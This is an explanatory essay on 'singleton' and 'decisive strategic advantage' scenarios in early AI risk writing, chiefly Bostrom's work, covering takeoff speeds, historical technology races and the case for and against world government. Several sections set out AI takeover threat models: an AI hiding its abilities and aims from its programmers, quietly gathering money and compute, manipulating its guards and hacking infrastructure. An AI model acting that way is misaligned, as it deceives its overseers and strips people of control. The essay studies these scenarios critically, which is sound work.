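# Decisive strategic advantage and singleton stories in early AI risk writing

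## The recurring story and its seven assumptions

The terms "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage" come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and belong to the early literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, roughly what philosophers, physicists and AI theorists wrote before 2020. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, which could lead to a singleton. Several writers built much the same story around these ideas, and people who work on AI risk still disagree about how much of it to believe.

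In the recurring story, one project, perhaps at a company or a government laboratory, builds an AI that is good at AI research and sets it to work on itself. Each version designs a better one, and within days or months the system is far ahead of humans at nearly everything. Few outsiders know, because the project keeps quiet or events move too quickly for the news to get out. The project (or the AI itself) uses its lead to gain money, technology and influence, and then a degree of control that no rival can contest. By the time governments understand what has happened, they can do little about it, and the new order lasts.

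Most of the people who told this story worked at one of three organisations. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013, when it changed its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University (MIRI 2013). The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is a nonprofit that makes grants and lobbies governments. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* page lists the physicist Max Tegmark as one of the institute's five founders.

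### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea of an AI that improves itself is older than all three. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in a few sentences of his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to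 keep it under control". In *The Last Invention of Man*, the magazine version of Tegmark's Omega Team tale published in Nautilus, a fictional group of company researchers bases its whole strategy on this passage.

The argument has a gap. The definition implies that the machine is a better designer than any human, but not that it can design something better than itself, or do so quickly. Even the best designer might find the next improvement very hard to make.

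Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a simple equation that makes the gap easier to see:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power" (the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality) and R is "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Suppose the system does all of its own design work, so that O equals I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as I = A·e^(t/R). If R rises in proportion to I, growth is linear and there is no explosion, because the problems get harder at the same rate as the system gets better at solving them.

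Bostrom also worked through a case in which R falls as intelligence rises. Human effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months, until the machine contributes as much as everyone else combined. From that point, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. At 18 months the formula gives infinity, so the assumptions must have broken down by then. Bostrom offered these curves as illustrations and conceded that nobody knew the true shape of R near human level. Good's conclusion depends on that shape, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine.

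### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Bostrom also described a moderate takeoff, lasting months to a few years.

The speed of takeoff determines how people can respond. In a fast takeoff, only preparations already made are of any use. If takeoff lasts months, existing institutions can act, but nobody has time to set up new ones. Over decades, governments can negotiate treaties and correct their mistakes. Speed also affects who wins. A three-month lead matters little in a takeoff that lasts twenty years, but in one that lasts a week, the leading project finishes before the next one starts.

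Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though he granted that no change of comparable size had ever happened so quickly. One reason was that AI might be held back for years by one missing insight, then pass straight through human level once somebody found it. Another was that a project with working software could buy or rent far more computers to run it on. A third was that a machine might understand text only as well as a ten-year-old but read at computer speed, and so finish the Library of Congress in a few weeks. This last reason has held up poorly, because large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are trained on much of the internet before they reach human level and so have much less to gain from reading it afterwards.

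The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the expectation of a fast takeoff to the kind of AI that many early writers had in mind. They pictured an explicitly programmed system, something like an old chess engine. Such a system needs no long training run, so its designers, or the system itself, could revise it very quickly. Language models do need long training runs, and for them pimpale expects a "slow takeoff" at best, meaning one that takes months to years. Bostrom would have called most of that range moderate. Recent writers often use "slow" in pimpale's sense, so it helps to check which sense a writer means. A "slow" takeoff of eight months would give governments only a small fraction of the time that a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense would.

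### Two precedents

Early writers had no example of an intelligence explosion to reason from, so they borrowed from other events, most obviously the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It showed that one well-funded project could gather much of the world's talent in a field and build a weapon that nobody else had. It also supplied a motive, since the members of the Omega Team in Nautilus, much like many of the Manhattan Project's physicists, join because they are convinced that somebody less idealistic will otherwise succeed first.

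Later events fit the story less well. Soviet spies passed on data from the American programme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. For some years the United States still had the only practical means of delivering such weapons, and several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war during that time. As pimpale recounts, the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people it would kill. The bomb is therefore good evidence that one project can get ahead in a technology of great military importance, but poor evidence that the project can keep its secrets or that the leader will use the advantage to conquer everyone else before it runs out.

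The other precedent was a forecast. The engineer K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (spring 1986, according to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded) popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things with atomic precision. If one power mastered this well before the others, it might outproduce and outgun them. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) cited Drexler for scenarios in which a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology gives a single agency a decisive lead.

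A later book, *Unbounding the Future*, describes the race itself in a chapter called *Policy and Prospects*, published online by the Foresight Institute. In its scenario, Japan leads, Europe is second and resents it, and the United States starts late but picks up speed. Smaller efforts can't keep up. Military research goes on both openly and in secret, and strategists who simulate nanotechnology wars on their computers are shaken by the results. The scenario contains much of the later AI story, but with three serious competitors instead of one runaway leader. Nanotechnology also stayed in the AI versions, often as something a superintelligent machine invents in order to act on the physical world. Drexler's scenario is weaker support for the story than the bomb, because nobody has built the technology, so nobody has seen what a leading power would do with it.

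### The seven assumptions

For the whole story to come true, seven things have to hold.

1. *Self-acceleration.* AI sharply speeds up AI research. This is false if each improvement makes the next one so much harder that the extra machine effort brings no gain in speed, or if the work has to wait for chips and experiments that no amount of cleverness can hurry.
2. *One project far ahead.* The leading project opens up a large gap over the next one. This is false if several projects go through takeoff at about the same time, or if followers copy the leader's methods as fast as the leader finds them.
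3. *Secrecy.* The project can hide its lead. This is false if its hiring, its chip orders or its electricity use give it away, or if a spy does.
4. *Conversion into power.* The lead brings economic, political or military power. This is false if new weapons need so much energy, testing and factory time that intelligence alone doesn't produce them soon enough, or if the victim can still hit back with nuclear missiles.
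5. *Willingness to use it.* Whoever holds the advantage takes control with it. This is false if the holder finds the cost too high or the act wrong.
6. *Weak reaction by others.* Rivals and governments fail to respond in time. This is false if a state takes over the project, or an adversary sabotages or bombs its data centres, while it is still vulnerable.
7. *Permanence.* The resulting control lasts. This is false if others eventually catch up, or if the people in charge fall out and the system breaks apart.

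If each of the seven assumptions had an 80% chance and they were independent, the whole story would have about a 21% chance. But they are not independent, as a believer in fast takeoff can fairly point out. If takeoff takes a week, one project is very likely to be alone in front, it has to keep its secret only for that week, and governments have almost no time to react, so most of the list follows from the speed. Someone who expects takeoff to last several years has to defend the assumptions about secrecy, rivals and governments one at a time, and each is harder to believe.

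Having the means to take over and being willing to do it are also separate matters, and definitions of a decisive strategic advantage differ on whether it requires both. By Bostrom's definition, a project has the advantage whether or not it ever acts on it. In pimpale's version, the holder must also have the plausible political will to use it. A disease that would kill 99% of humanity might then give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy, which would never release it. This is a reasonable way to assess particular weapons, but it makes the fifth assumption part of the fourth, and the American record after 1945 suggests that one can hold without the other.

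### Takeover by people and takeover by an AI

The same plot can describe two different events, and discussions of AI risk often shift between them. People may take over the world by using an AI that obeys them, or the AI may take over and its makers lose control along with everyone else. Good's condition that the machine be docile separates the two cases, because power goes to whoever gives a docile machine its orders.

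Tegmark's Omega Team keeps its AI disconnected from the internet, and the team itself takes over. In a scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the AI is the one that takes over. It becomes better at AI design than its programmers, hides its abilities and aims from them, quietly gathers money and computing power, and acts openly only once nobody can stop it.

Several of the assumptions mean different things depending on whether people or an AI takes over. People planning a takeover have to keep it secret from outsiders, and any member of the team might talk. An AI with plans of its own has to deceive the team as well, but it has no colleagues who might leak. Willingness also differs, because members of a human group may have scruples or fear that a smaller clique will push them out once the group has won. Bostrom argued that an AI acting as a single agent would have no such internal quarrels,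 and that it need not share the human dislike of large gambles. Real AI systems may or may not behave like that, but the point about human groups holds either way.

The two kinds of takeover also need different remedies, which is the main practical reason to distinguish them. Research that makes AI systems reliably do what their developers want lowers the risk of a takeover by an AI. It does not protect against a takeover by the developers, and could even help them, since anyone planning to seize power with an AI needs one that follows orders. Protection against the developers has to come from laws, outside oversight, and arrangements that prevent any small group from having sole command of the system. A takeover can also begin as one kind and end as the other, if a project's leaders seize control with an AI that they wrongly believe to be obedient.

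## Bostrom's singleton essay

Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers control by people or by an AI, along with several arrangements that nobody would call a takeover. Bostrom set it out in *What is a Singleton?*, a seven-page note from 2005 that grew out of informal remarks from 2002 and appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006. In a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, Bostrom (1998) had already described a singleton as a power with no external competition, limited only by nature and by its own standards.

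### The definition and the kinds of singleton

Under the 2005 definition, the agency at the top can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain has to include everyone within reach. Bostrom wrote that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations nearby. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

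A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet this definition. So could a friendly superintelligent machine, provided nothing else was strong enough to threaten it or block its plans. Bostrom also lists a "transcending upload", a human mind that runs on a computer and has become superintelligent through enhancement.

A singleton can exist without a ruler. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check who else has, holdouts are at a disadvantage, so they join out of self-interest. If the code is also detailed enough to produce coordinated action across the world, Bostrom counts it as a singleton.

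Another possibility is that all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values. The "agency" then consists of those values and everyone who holds them. Bostrom had earlier used a similar idea in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) to suggest why no aliens have reached Earth. If there is a sound reason not to colonise space, every superintelligent machine might discover it, and every advanced civilisation might take its machines' advice.

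An ordinary world government is therefore only one type of singleton. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, so quietly that the people living under it hardly noticed. Bostrom wrote in another 1998 post that a singleton could contain many independent minds. A world government that a rebellion could overthrow would not be a singleton, because it would lack the first of the two powers.

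All the types can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and the result is worse for everyone. Peter McCluskey, writing on the same mailing list, objected early on to the breadth of the idea. He suggested that Bostrom's concept should properly be called "noncoercive world government", and that the phrase sounded odd for good reason. Bostrom answered that freedom from coercion doesn't mean getting everything one wants. If people lived as uploads, the singleton could make it physically impossible for them to harm or rob one another. That might work for minds in a computer whose rules somebody else writes, but McCluskey had a point, because people with bodies would still need someone to police them.

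### Arguments for and against a singleton

Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and the case for a good one rests on four coordination problems.

Arms races are the most familiar problem that a singleton could solve. They are expensive even when no war follows. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a much worse case, in which two evenly matched powers acquire molecular nanotechnology. Each has a strong reason to out-build the other and, in a crisis, to strike first, so the build-up continues until a crisis starts a war. Neither side can safely stop alone, but an authority above both could make them stop together. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) again lists, among the ways new technology could destabilise civilisation, arms races that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first.

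A race to colonise space has a similar structure. The economist Robin Hanson modelled it in 1998 and found that, without a singleton, competing colonists would use up the unowned resources of space. Selection favours those who spend everything they have on sending out more colonists, even if the resources might have had better uses.

The third problem is extreme inequality, in which one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources.

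The fourth is harmful evolutionary pressure, which Bostrom (2004) worked out at length in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In his scenario, a population of uploads can double within days. Those who give up leisure, or who replace more and more of their own thinking with specialised modules, do more work and make more copies of themselves. Eventually there may be nobody left who enjoys anything, and perhaps nobody who is conscious, although the economy is thriving. A single country could tax the most efficient types and subsidise the others, but it would then fall behind countries that didn't, and selection would continue between countries. A singleton could keep such a policy because it would have no rivals.

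Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. The reasoning is good, but the conclusion is partly a matter of definition, because Bostrom counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and so almost any arrangement strong enough to control evolution would qualify. Bostrom claimed only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that uncontrolled evolution won't go badly, not that it will.

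The case against a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad at once, with no other states to limit the damage. When one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it economically or invade it, its people can leave, foreign technology eventually gets in, and the sight of better-run societies encourages reform or revolt. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it as a safeguard, which may help it stay good, but a bad singleton has no reason to do this.

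A singleton would also have lesser drawbacks, such as extra bureaucracy and the danger of war if somebody tries to create one by force while others are still strong. The 2004 paper ends with a similar warning that a singleton would reduce some risks but could let an oppressive regime become global and permanent.

### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not. This is much weaker than the "singleton thesis" of the 1998 reply to Yudkowsky, which predicted a permanent singleton in the "non-distant future". By 2005, Bostrom had dropped the timeframe and made permanence a separate question.

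The definition is so broad that someone who expects a democratic world federation in the year 3000 and someone who expects a machine to seize power next decade can both accept the hypothesis. Bostrom's judgment that it is "more likely than not" is therefore not an estimate of how likely a machine takeover is.

The first argument for the hypothesis is a historical trend toward higher levels of political organisation. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then city-states, then nation states, and more recently multinational organisations and regional alliances have formed above the nation states. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

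The last step, however, differs from all the earlier ones because a singleton would have no rivals. Bands, cities and nations grew up among rivals, and fear of those rivals helped to hold them together. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a magazine essay attacking the hypothesis, relies heavily on the claim that people and states unite against outside resistance and drift apart without it. If so, the trend could stop just short of a singleton. Recent history is also mixed. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, which is evidence of wider cooperation but also of many more sovereign states.

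Bostrom thought that surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, better communications and AI might all make a singleton easier to form. Cryptography might make it harder, at least for a singleton that relies on central control, because people could hide more of their lives and business from it. Bostrom did not weigh these technologies against each other, so the list gives little reason to think a singleton more or less likely.

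Political support might also grow gradually if coordination problems became more pressing, or suddenly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars. Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024) calls it unlikely that everyone will agree on one world order. That is surely right, but the leading powers could agree among themselves and impose their agreement on everyone else.

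### One agency with a decisive lead

The takeover story takes up two sentences of the 2005 essay. Bostrom called a singleton a plausible outcome of a breakthrough that puts one agency decisively ahead. The agency could then use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the fields that matter most for its security. Bostrom did not explain how the lead would arise, how large it would have to be, or what others would be doing in the meantime.

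*Existential Risks* explains the mechanism in more detail. In one scenario, an enhanced upload undergoes an intelligence explosion. If the explosion is sudden, the upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else remains at roughly human level. It can then invent new technologies quickly and, if it wants, prevent anyone else from uploading. Bostrom also describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and forms a world government based on the group's own values. Neither scenario requires secrecy, because a sufficiently sudden change leaves rivals no time to act on what they know.

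In the 2005 essay, a runaway project is one of several routes to a singleton, alongside gradual political integration, a response to catastrophe, a spreading moral code and a convergence of values. It is also a danger that a singleton might prevent. The inequality problem above involves a single winner, and Bostrom argued that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

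But the safeguard has to exist before the breakthrough, and states have so far built nothing close to it. The agreed route is realistic only if takeoff is slow or governments act on a danger they have not yet seen.

Twenty years later, Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, described a more modest arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. One or more companies would develop it within a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries and some protection against expropriation. Bostrom contrasted this with calls for a Manhattan Project or a new international organisation, described it as "basically the status quo", and said he was not strongly convinced that it was best. Wide shareholding would spread the profits of a winning project, but less clearly its control. The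 proposal is compatible with the singleton hypothesis, which concerns the eventual outcome.

### Could a singleton last forever?

Bostrom wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging. Most dictatorships have had to fear both revolt at home and defeat abroad. A singleton has no foreign enemies by definition, so if technology also removed the danger of revolt, it is hard to see what would bring the singleton down.

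Distance is one candidate, because a singleton that spreads across the galaxy has to govern colonies it can't reach for thousands of years. In a footnote to the 2004 paper, Bostrom proposed giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including a law that their descendants must share this desire. Checks on each new generation would improve with technology, so that the probability of defection would approach zero.

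That condition isn't quite strong enough. Suppose the chance that generation n defects is 1/(n+1), independently of the others. This chance approaches zero, but so does the chance of getting through N generations without a defection, which is 1/(N+1), so somebody eventually defects. If the chance falls as 1/(n+1)² instead, the probability of never having a defection stays above one half. The checks must therefore improve fast enough to keep that probability above zero, and faster still if the number of colonies is growing. Bostrom's fallback was for the singleton to delay colonisation until its control technology was good enough.

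Palladium objects that the singleton would break up from within, even on one planet. Any large system needs specialised parts, and parts such as armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities develop their own interests even when they agree about ultimate goals. An outside enemy gives them a reason to cooperate, but inside a world hegemon each faction gains most by competing with the others. Palladium expects the same of an AI, whose data centres on two coasts might end up in conflict. It adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results seem to prevent any consistent system from fully modelling its own consequences, and that MIRI spent years looking for provably stable agent designs without success.

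Factions alone don't refute Bostrom, who allowed for fierce competition inside a singleton. But the top level would have to keep that competition within limits, and no empire has managed this indefinitely, which supports Palladium's argument. Past rulers, however, could not copy a loyal official or inspect one's motives, and a singleton made of software might be able to do both. Palladium's mathematical argument is weaker, because Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about itself, and a regime can last ten thousand years without a proof that it will.

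Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) questions the definition. Some threats may destroy an agency whatever it does, even if it can delay them, in which case no agency could prevent every threat. Bostrom had conceded something close to this in 2002, when he noted that a civilisation would eventually exhaust the resources within its reach. Taken literally, "perpetually" is probably too strong. This makes little practical difference, because a tyranny that lasts until the stars burn out is as bad as a permanent one for everybody who lives under it.

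Bostrom's later wording is cautious. In his 2009 handbook chapter *The Future of Humanity*, he called a singleton "one possibility" and wrote that new technologies for surveillance and law enforcement could "perhaps" make it immune to internal revolt.

### Which of the seven assumptions the essay makes

A singleton could arise by treaty and later fall apart, so the singleton hypothesis does not depend on any of the seven assumptions, but Bostrom's two sentences about a decisive lead depend on several. In them, he assumed without argument that one agency is far ahead and that its lead gives it power over the others. He also implicitly assumed a weak reaction by the others, since rivals who responded in time would not let the leader shut them out.

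Bostrom wrote only that the agency "could" use its superiority, which leaves open whether it would choose to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a more recent analysis, describes a point at which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next in the world, and notes that the project might choose to give power back, for example by releasing its models openly. The 2005 essay does not include the assumption of self-acceleration, although the takeover by an upload in *Existential Risks* depends on it, and neither work includes the assumption of secrecy. Bostrom discussed the assumption of permanence most directly, but qualified it with "might".

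## Decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's Superintelligence

The 2005 essay did not explain how one agency could get decisively ahead of everyone else. Bostrom (2014) discussed this in two chapters of *Superintelligence*. Chapter 5 is about whether the leading AI project would pull far enough ahead to dominate the world, and whether it would then choose to. Chapter 6 is about what a superintelligent machine could do with its intelligence.

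A decisive strategic advantage has to be enough for "complete world domination". A company that made half the world's profits would not have one if a government could still close it down, nor would a state that could defeat every rival except one.

### The lead and the length of takeoff

Bostrom's central argument is that the shorter the takeoff is relative to the leading project's lead, the further ahead that project finishes. This develops the comparison sketched in the first section.

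Take a lead of six months. Suppose that both projects take off at the same speed, and that takeoff multiplies an AI's ability a thousandfold at a steady exponential rate. (The thousandfold is an arbitrary figure, chosen only to make the sums easy.) When the leader finishes, its ability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

1000^(g/T)

where g is the lead and T is the length of takeoff, provided that g is no longer than T.

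| Length of takeoff | Where the follower is when the leader finishes | Leader's ability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Almost six months from starting | More than 1,000 to 1 |
| One year | Halfway through | About 32 to 1 |
| Ten years | 95% of the way through | About 1.4 to 1 |

Bostrom's own example is the one-year case, except that growth is slow at first. The AI takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point beyond which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to become superintelligent. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Bostrom compared the two projects to cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the one in front gets over the top. He thought the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage,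 even though the two takeoffs overlap by six months.

Katja Grace (2014) noted in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, that before the crossover most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If both projects can use the same outside research, the lead may well shrink during those nine months.

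If the same example is stretched to ten years, going from crossover to superintelligence takes two and a half years, and the follower is two years past crossover when the leader finishes. A six-month lead could still be decisive, but only if most of the growth came in the last few months. Bostrom concluded that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several very probably would in a slow one, and that either outcome is possible in a moderate one.

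The lead can also change. Followers can copy the leader, and governments can tax it, seize it or break it up. Bostrom thought that copying might get harder once the gap was large, because the leader's newest ideas might work only on technology that the followers didn't have. The leader might also sabotage the followers. Even a follower watching the leader closely might need many months to switch to a better method.

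One member of Grace's reading group asked why a government with good enough spies couldn't simply run the leader's code. Another answered, years later, that the government might be slow to accept that its own method had lost, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. These reasons could explain a delay, though perhaps not one of many months. Bostrom conceded in an endnote that an AI could be especially easy to steal, since it is software that a thief could carry out on a portable drive.

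### Six technology races

To gauge how long leads usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | Leader | Nearest follower | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
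| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently targeted warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

(The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in 1953, but the 36 months evidently run to 1955, when it first tested one that got most of its power from fusion.)

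Bostrom summarised these lags as typically a few months to a few years, but they fall into two clusters: three are four months or less, three are at least three years, and none are in between. In a one-year takeoff, a follower three years behind would not have started when the leader finished. Even a four-month lag would matter in Bostrom's example, because the follower would be a month short of the crossover when the leader became superintelligent. With a one-month lag, the follower would be two months past the crossover, and the outcome would be much less certain.

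The six cases are a small sample from a single rivalry, and in many of them the follower had help from spies or published information. They also involved bombs and rockets, which take a long time to build and test. Bostrom suggested that mathematical inventions might be closer to AI, and gave the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Academics discovered two of its most important methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s, a lead of several years that the academics didn't know about.

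Technological leads have become much shorter over the long run. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, which nobody could do with a new technology now. Bostrom doubted that the average lead could shrink to nothing, because one project will usually happen to have better staff or a better idea. More competitors would narrow the gap between the top two projects, but only slowly, and there are rarely more than a handful of serious competitors.

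### Who would build it, and who would notice

Bostrom thought the winning project might be large or very small, and he could not rule out a lone hacker. If building a self-improving AI only required combining a few basic principles correctly, one person or a small team might supply the last idea, especially if other researchers had already published the others. An AI with many parts that needed a lot of tuning would favour a large project. So far large projects have been ahead, because training a leading model now takes data centres full of specialised chips.

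The people who build an AI may also be far fewer or far more than the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. But it answered to the US military, which answered to the government, which ultimately answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults. So the leading project Bostrom describes could be a dozen programmers acting on their own or a superpower.

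Bostrom expected any government that saw a takeoff coming to nationalise the projects on its territory. It might also try to acquire foreign projects through theft, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, and might destroy those it couldn't acquire. He was less sure that governments would see a takeoff coming. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking for signs of one, though he noted that they could be doing so secretly. He thought they would probably start once prestigious scientists believed that superintelligence might be close.

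An agency could then watch the few best-funded projects fairly easily, but preventing all other work would be much harder. Bostrom assumed that AI research needed only a personal computer, and a secret project could pose as ordinary software development. Still, capable researchers leave traces, such as papers, degrees and conference talks, that the agency could use to find most of them.

The agencies might still miss the breakthrough if it came without warning, if the subject became associated with cranks, or if companies lobbied against anyone who questioned a profitable business. The US government was slow to take up even the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who remained sceptical even when the project had reached full size.

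Bostrom then gave advice that helps explain why so much early writing is about small, unnoticed projects. He argued that private individuals can do little once states take charge, so activists who want the greatest effect may wish to plan mostly for cases in which states don't notice, even if they think those cases less likely. Someone who follows this advice will write a lot about secret projects without necessarily expecting one. Grace added that activists can also change how likely governments are to pay attention, which might be worth more than planning for their inattention.

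International collaboration would be another way to avoid a single winner with narrow aims. Countries have shared big scientific projects such as the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, but mainly to split the cost. With superintelligence, each country might hope to win alone, or fear that its partners would use what they learned in a secret project of their own. When President Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union at the 1986 Reykjavík summit, Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

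If countries did overcome this distrust, a well-funded joint project would have a good chance of finishing first, particularly if its rivals had to stay small to avoid detection. In a later chapter, Bostrom wrote that such a project would need extreme security and might have to cut its scientists off from the outside world. In comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage replied that isolating scientists makes less sense if building AI is a long, incremental process. Isolating a few hundred people for a year is just about imaginable, but a large research field can't work in isolation for twenty years.

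### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage still has to decide whether to use it. Bostrom's main precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. During those years and for some time afterwards, the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one.

The United States could have tried to form a singleton by force, by building as many bombs as possible, threatening to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme, and carrying out the threat if it failed to deter. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who favoured a first strike or the threat of one. The gentler alternative was to use the bomb as a bargaining chip to secure a United Nations without vetoes that would hold the only nuclear weapons.

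The United States tried a version of the gentler course with the Baruch Plan of 1946. Under the plan, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and a United Nations agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and all nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that no great power could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Force and persuasion overlapped, since Russell seems to have wanted to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept this same plan.

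It isn't clear that the American advantage was decisive. A commenter in Grace's reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have survived the loss of a few cities. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found it hard to take over the same way. Her point is a bigger problem for the AI story, which usually starts with a small group.

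Bostrom gave five reasons why a human organisation might hold back from forming a singleton.

The first concerns what people want. Most people would not stake all their money on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI might value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and so be readier to gamble. (Both bets are exactly fair, so such an AI would be indifferent to them as they stand, but it would accept either if the odds improved slightly.)

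People also don't always try to maximise anything. They settle for what is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as they think someone in their position should. They also have good reason to hesitate before doing something drastic and irreversible, because the outcome is uncertain. Revolutions, for example, often succeed but fail to produce what the revolutionaries promised. A superintelligence might foresee the result more clearly.

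The fourth reason is the danger of betrayal. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 can exclude the last 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the rules alone. A single-agent AI does not face this problem, but according to an endnote, a human group in control of one might.

Finally, conquering the world with atomic bombs would have been almost unthinkably destructive. But a country with a large enough lead in technology might be able to disarm every other country without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. Bostrom thought a first strike would then be much more tempting. If the aim was a fair and representative world government, he was not sure there would be any cogent moral objection.

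One of these arguments also makes a human takeover more likely, because a conquest that took few resources and no bloodshed would tempt anyone. The other four reasons are about human psychology and organisations, and Bostrom claimed only that they need not restrain an AI. Whether they do depends on how people build it. A developer could train an AI to refuse certain actions whatever the benefit, just as some people refuse them. Bostrom concluded only that a superintelligence with a large enough advantage would be more likely than a human organisation to use it.

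### The six superpowers and the takeover by an AI

The argument so far assumes that intelligence brings power. In chapter 6, Bostrom listed six tasks that matter for taking over the world, and said that a system with enough skill at one of them has the corresponding "superpower". *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's post on this chapter, explains that enough skill means being substantially better at the task than the rest of civilisation combined.

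- *Intelligence amplification* is skill at AI research, which the system can use to improve itself.
- *Strategizing* is skill at planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents.
- *Social manipulation* covers persuasion, for example of the people who guard an isolated AI or of a government.
- *Hacking* could bring computing power, money and control of infrastructure or military robots.
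- *Technology research* could produce weapons, surveillance and the means to colonise space.
- *Economic productivity* brings wealth, which buys hardware, services and influence.

An AI doesn't need all six skills at the start. One that excels at AI research can give itself the others, and one that is good at strategy can arrange for humans to improve it. So Bostrom thought that even an AI that began as a clumsy, bookish program might not stay that way.

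Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the *pre-criticality* phase, scientists build a "seed AI" that can improve itself with help from its programmers, who do most of the work at first. The *recursive self-improvement* phase begins when the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. An intelligence explosion follows, and by the end of it the AI has all six superpowers.

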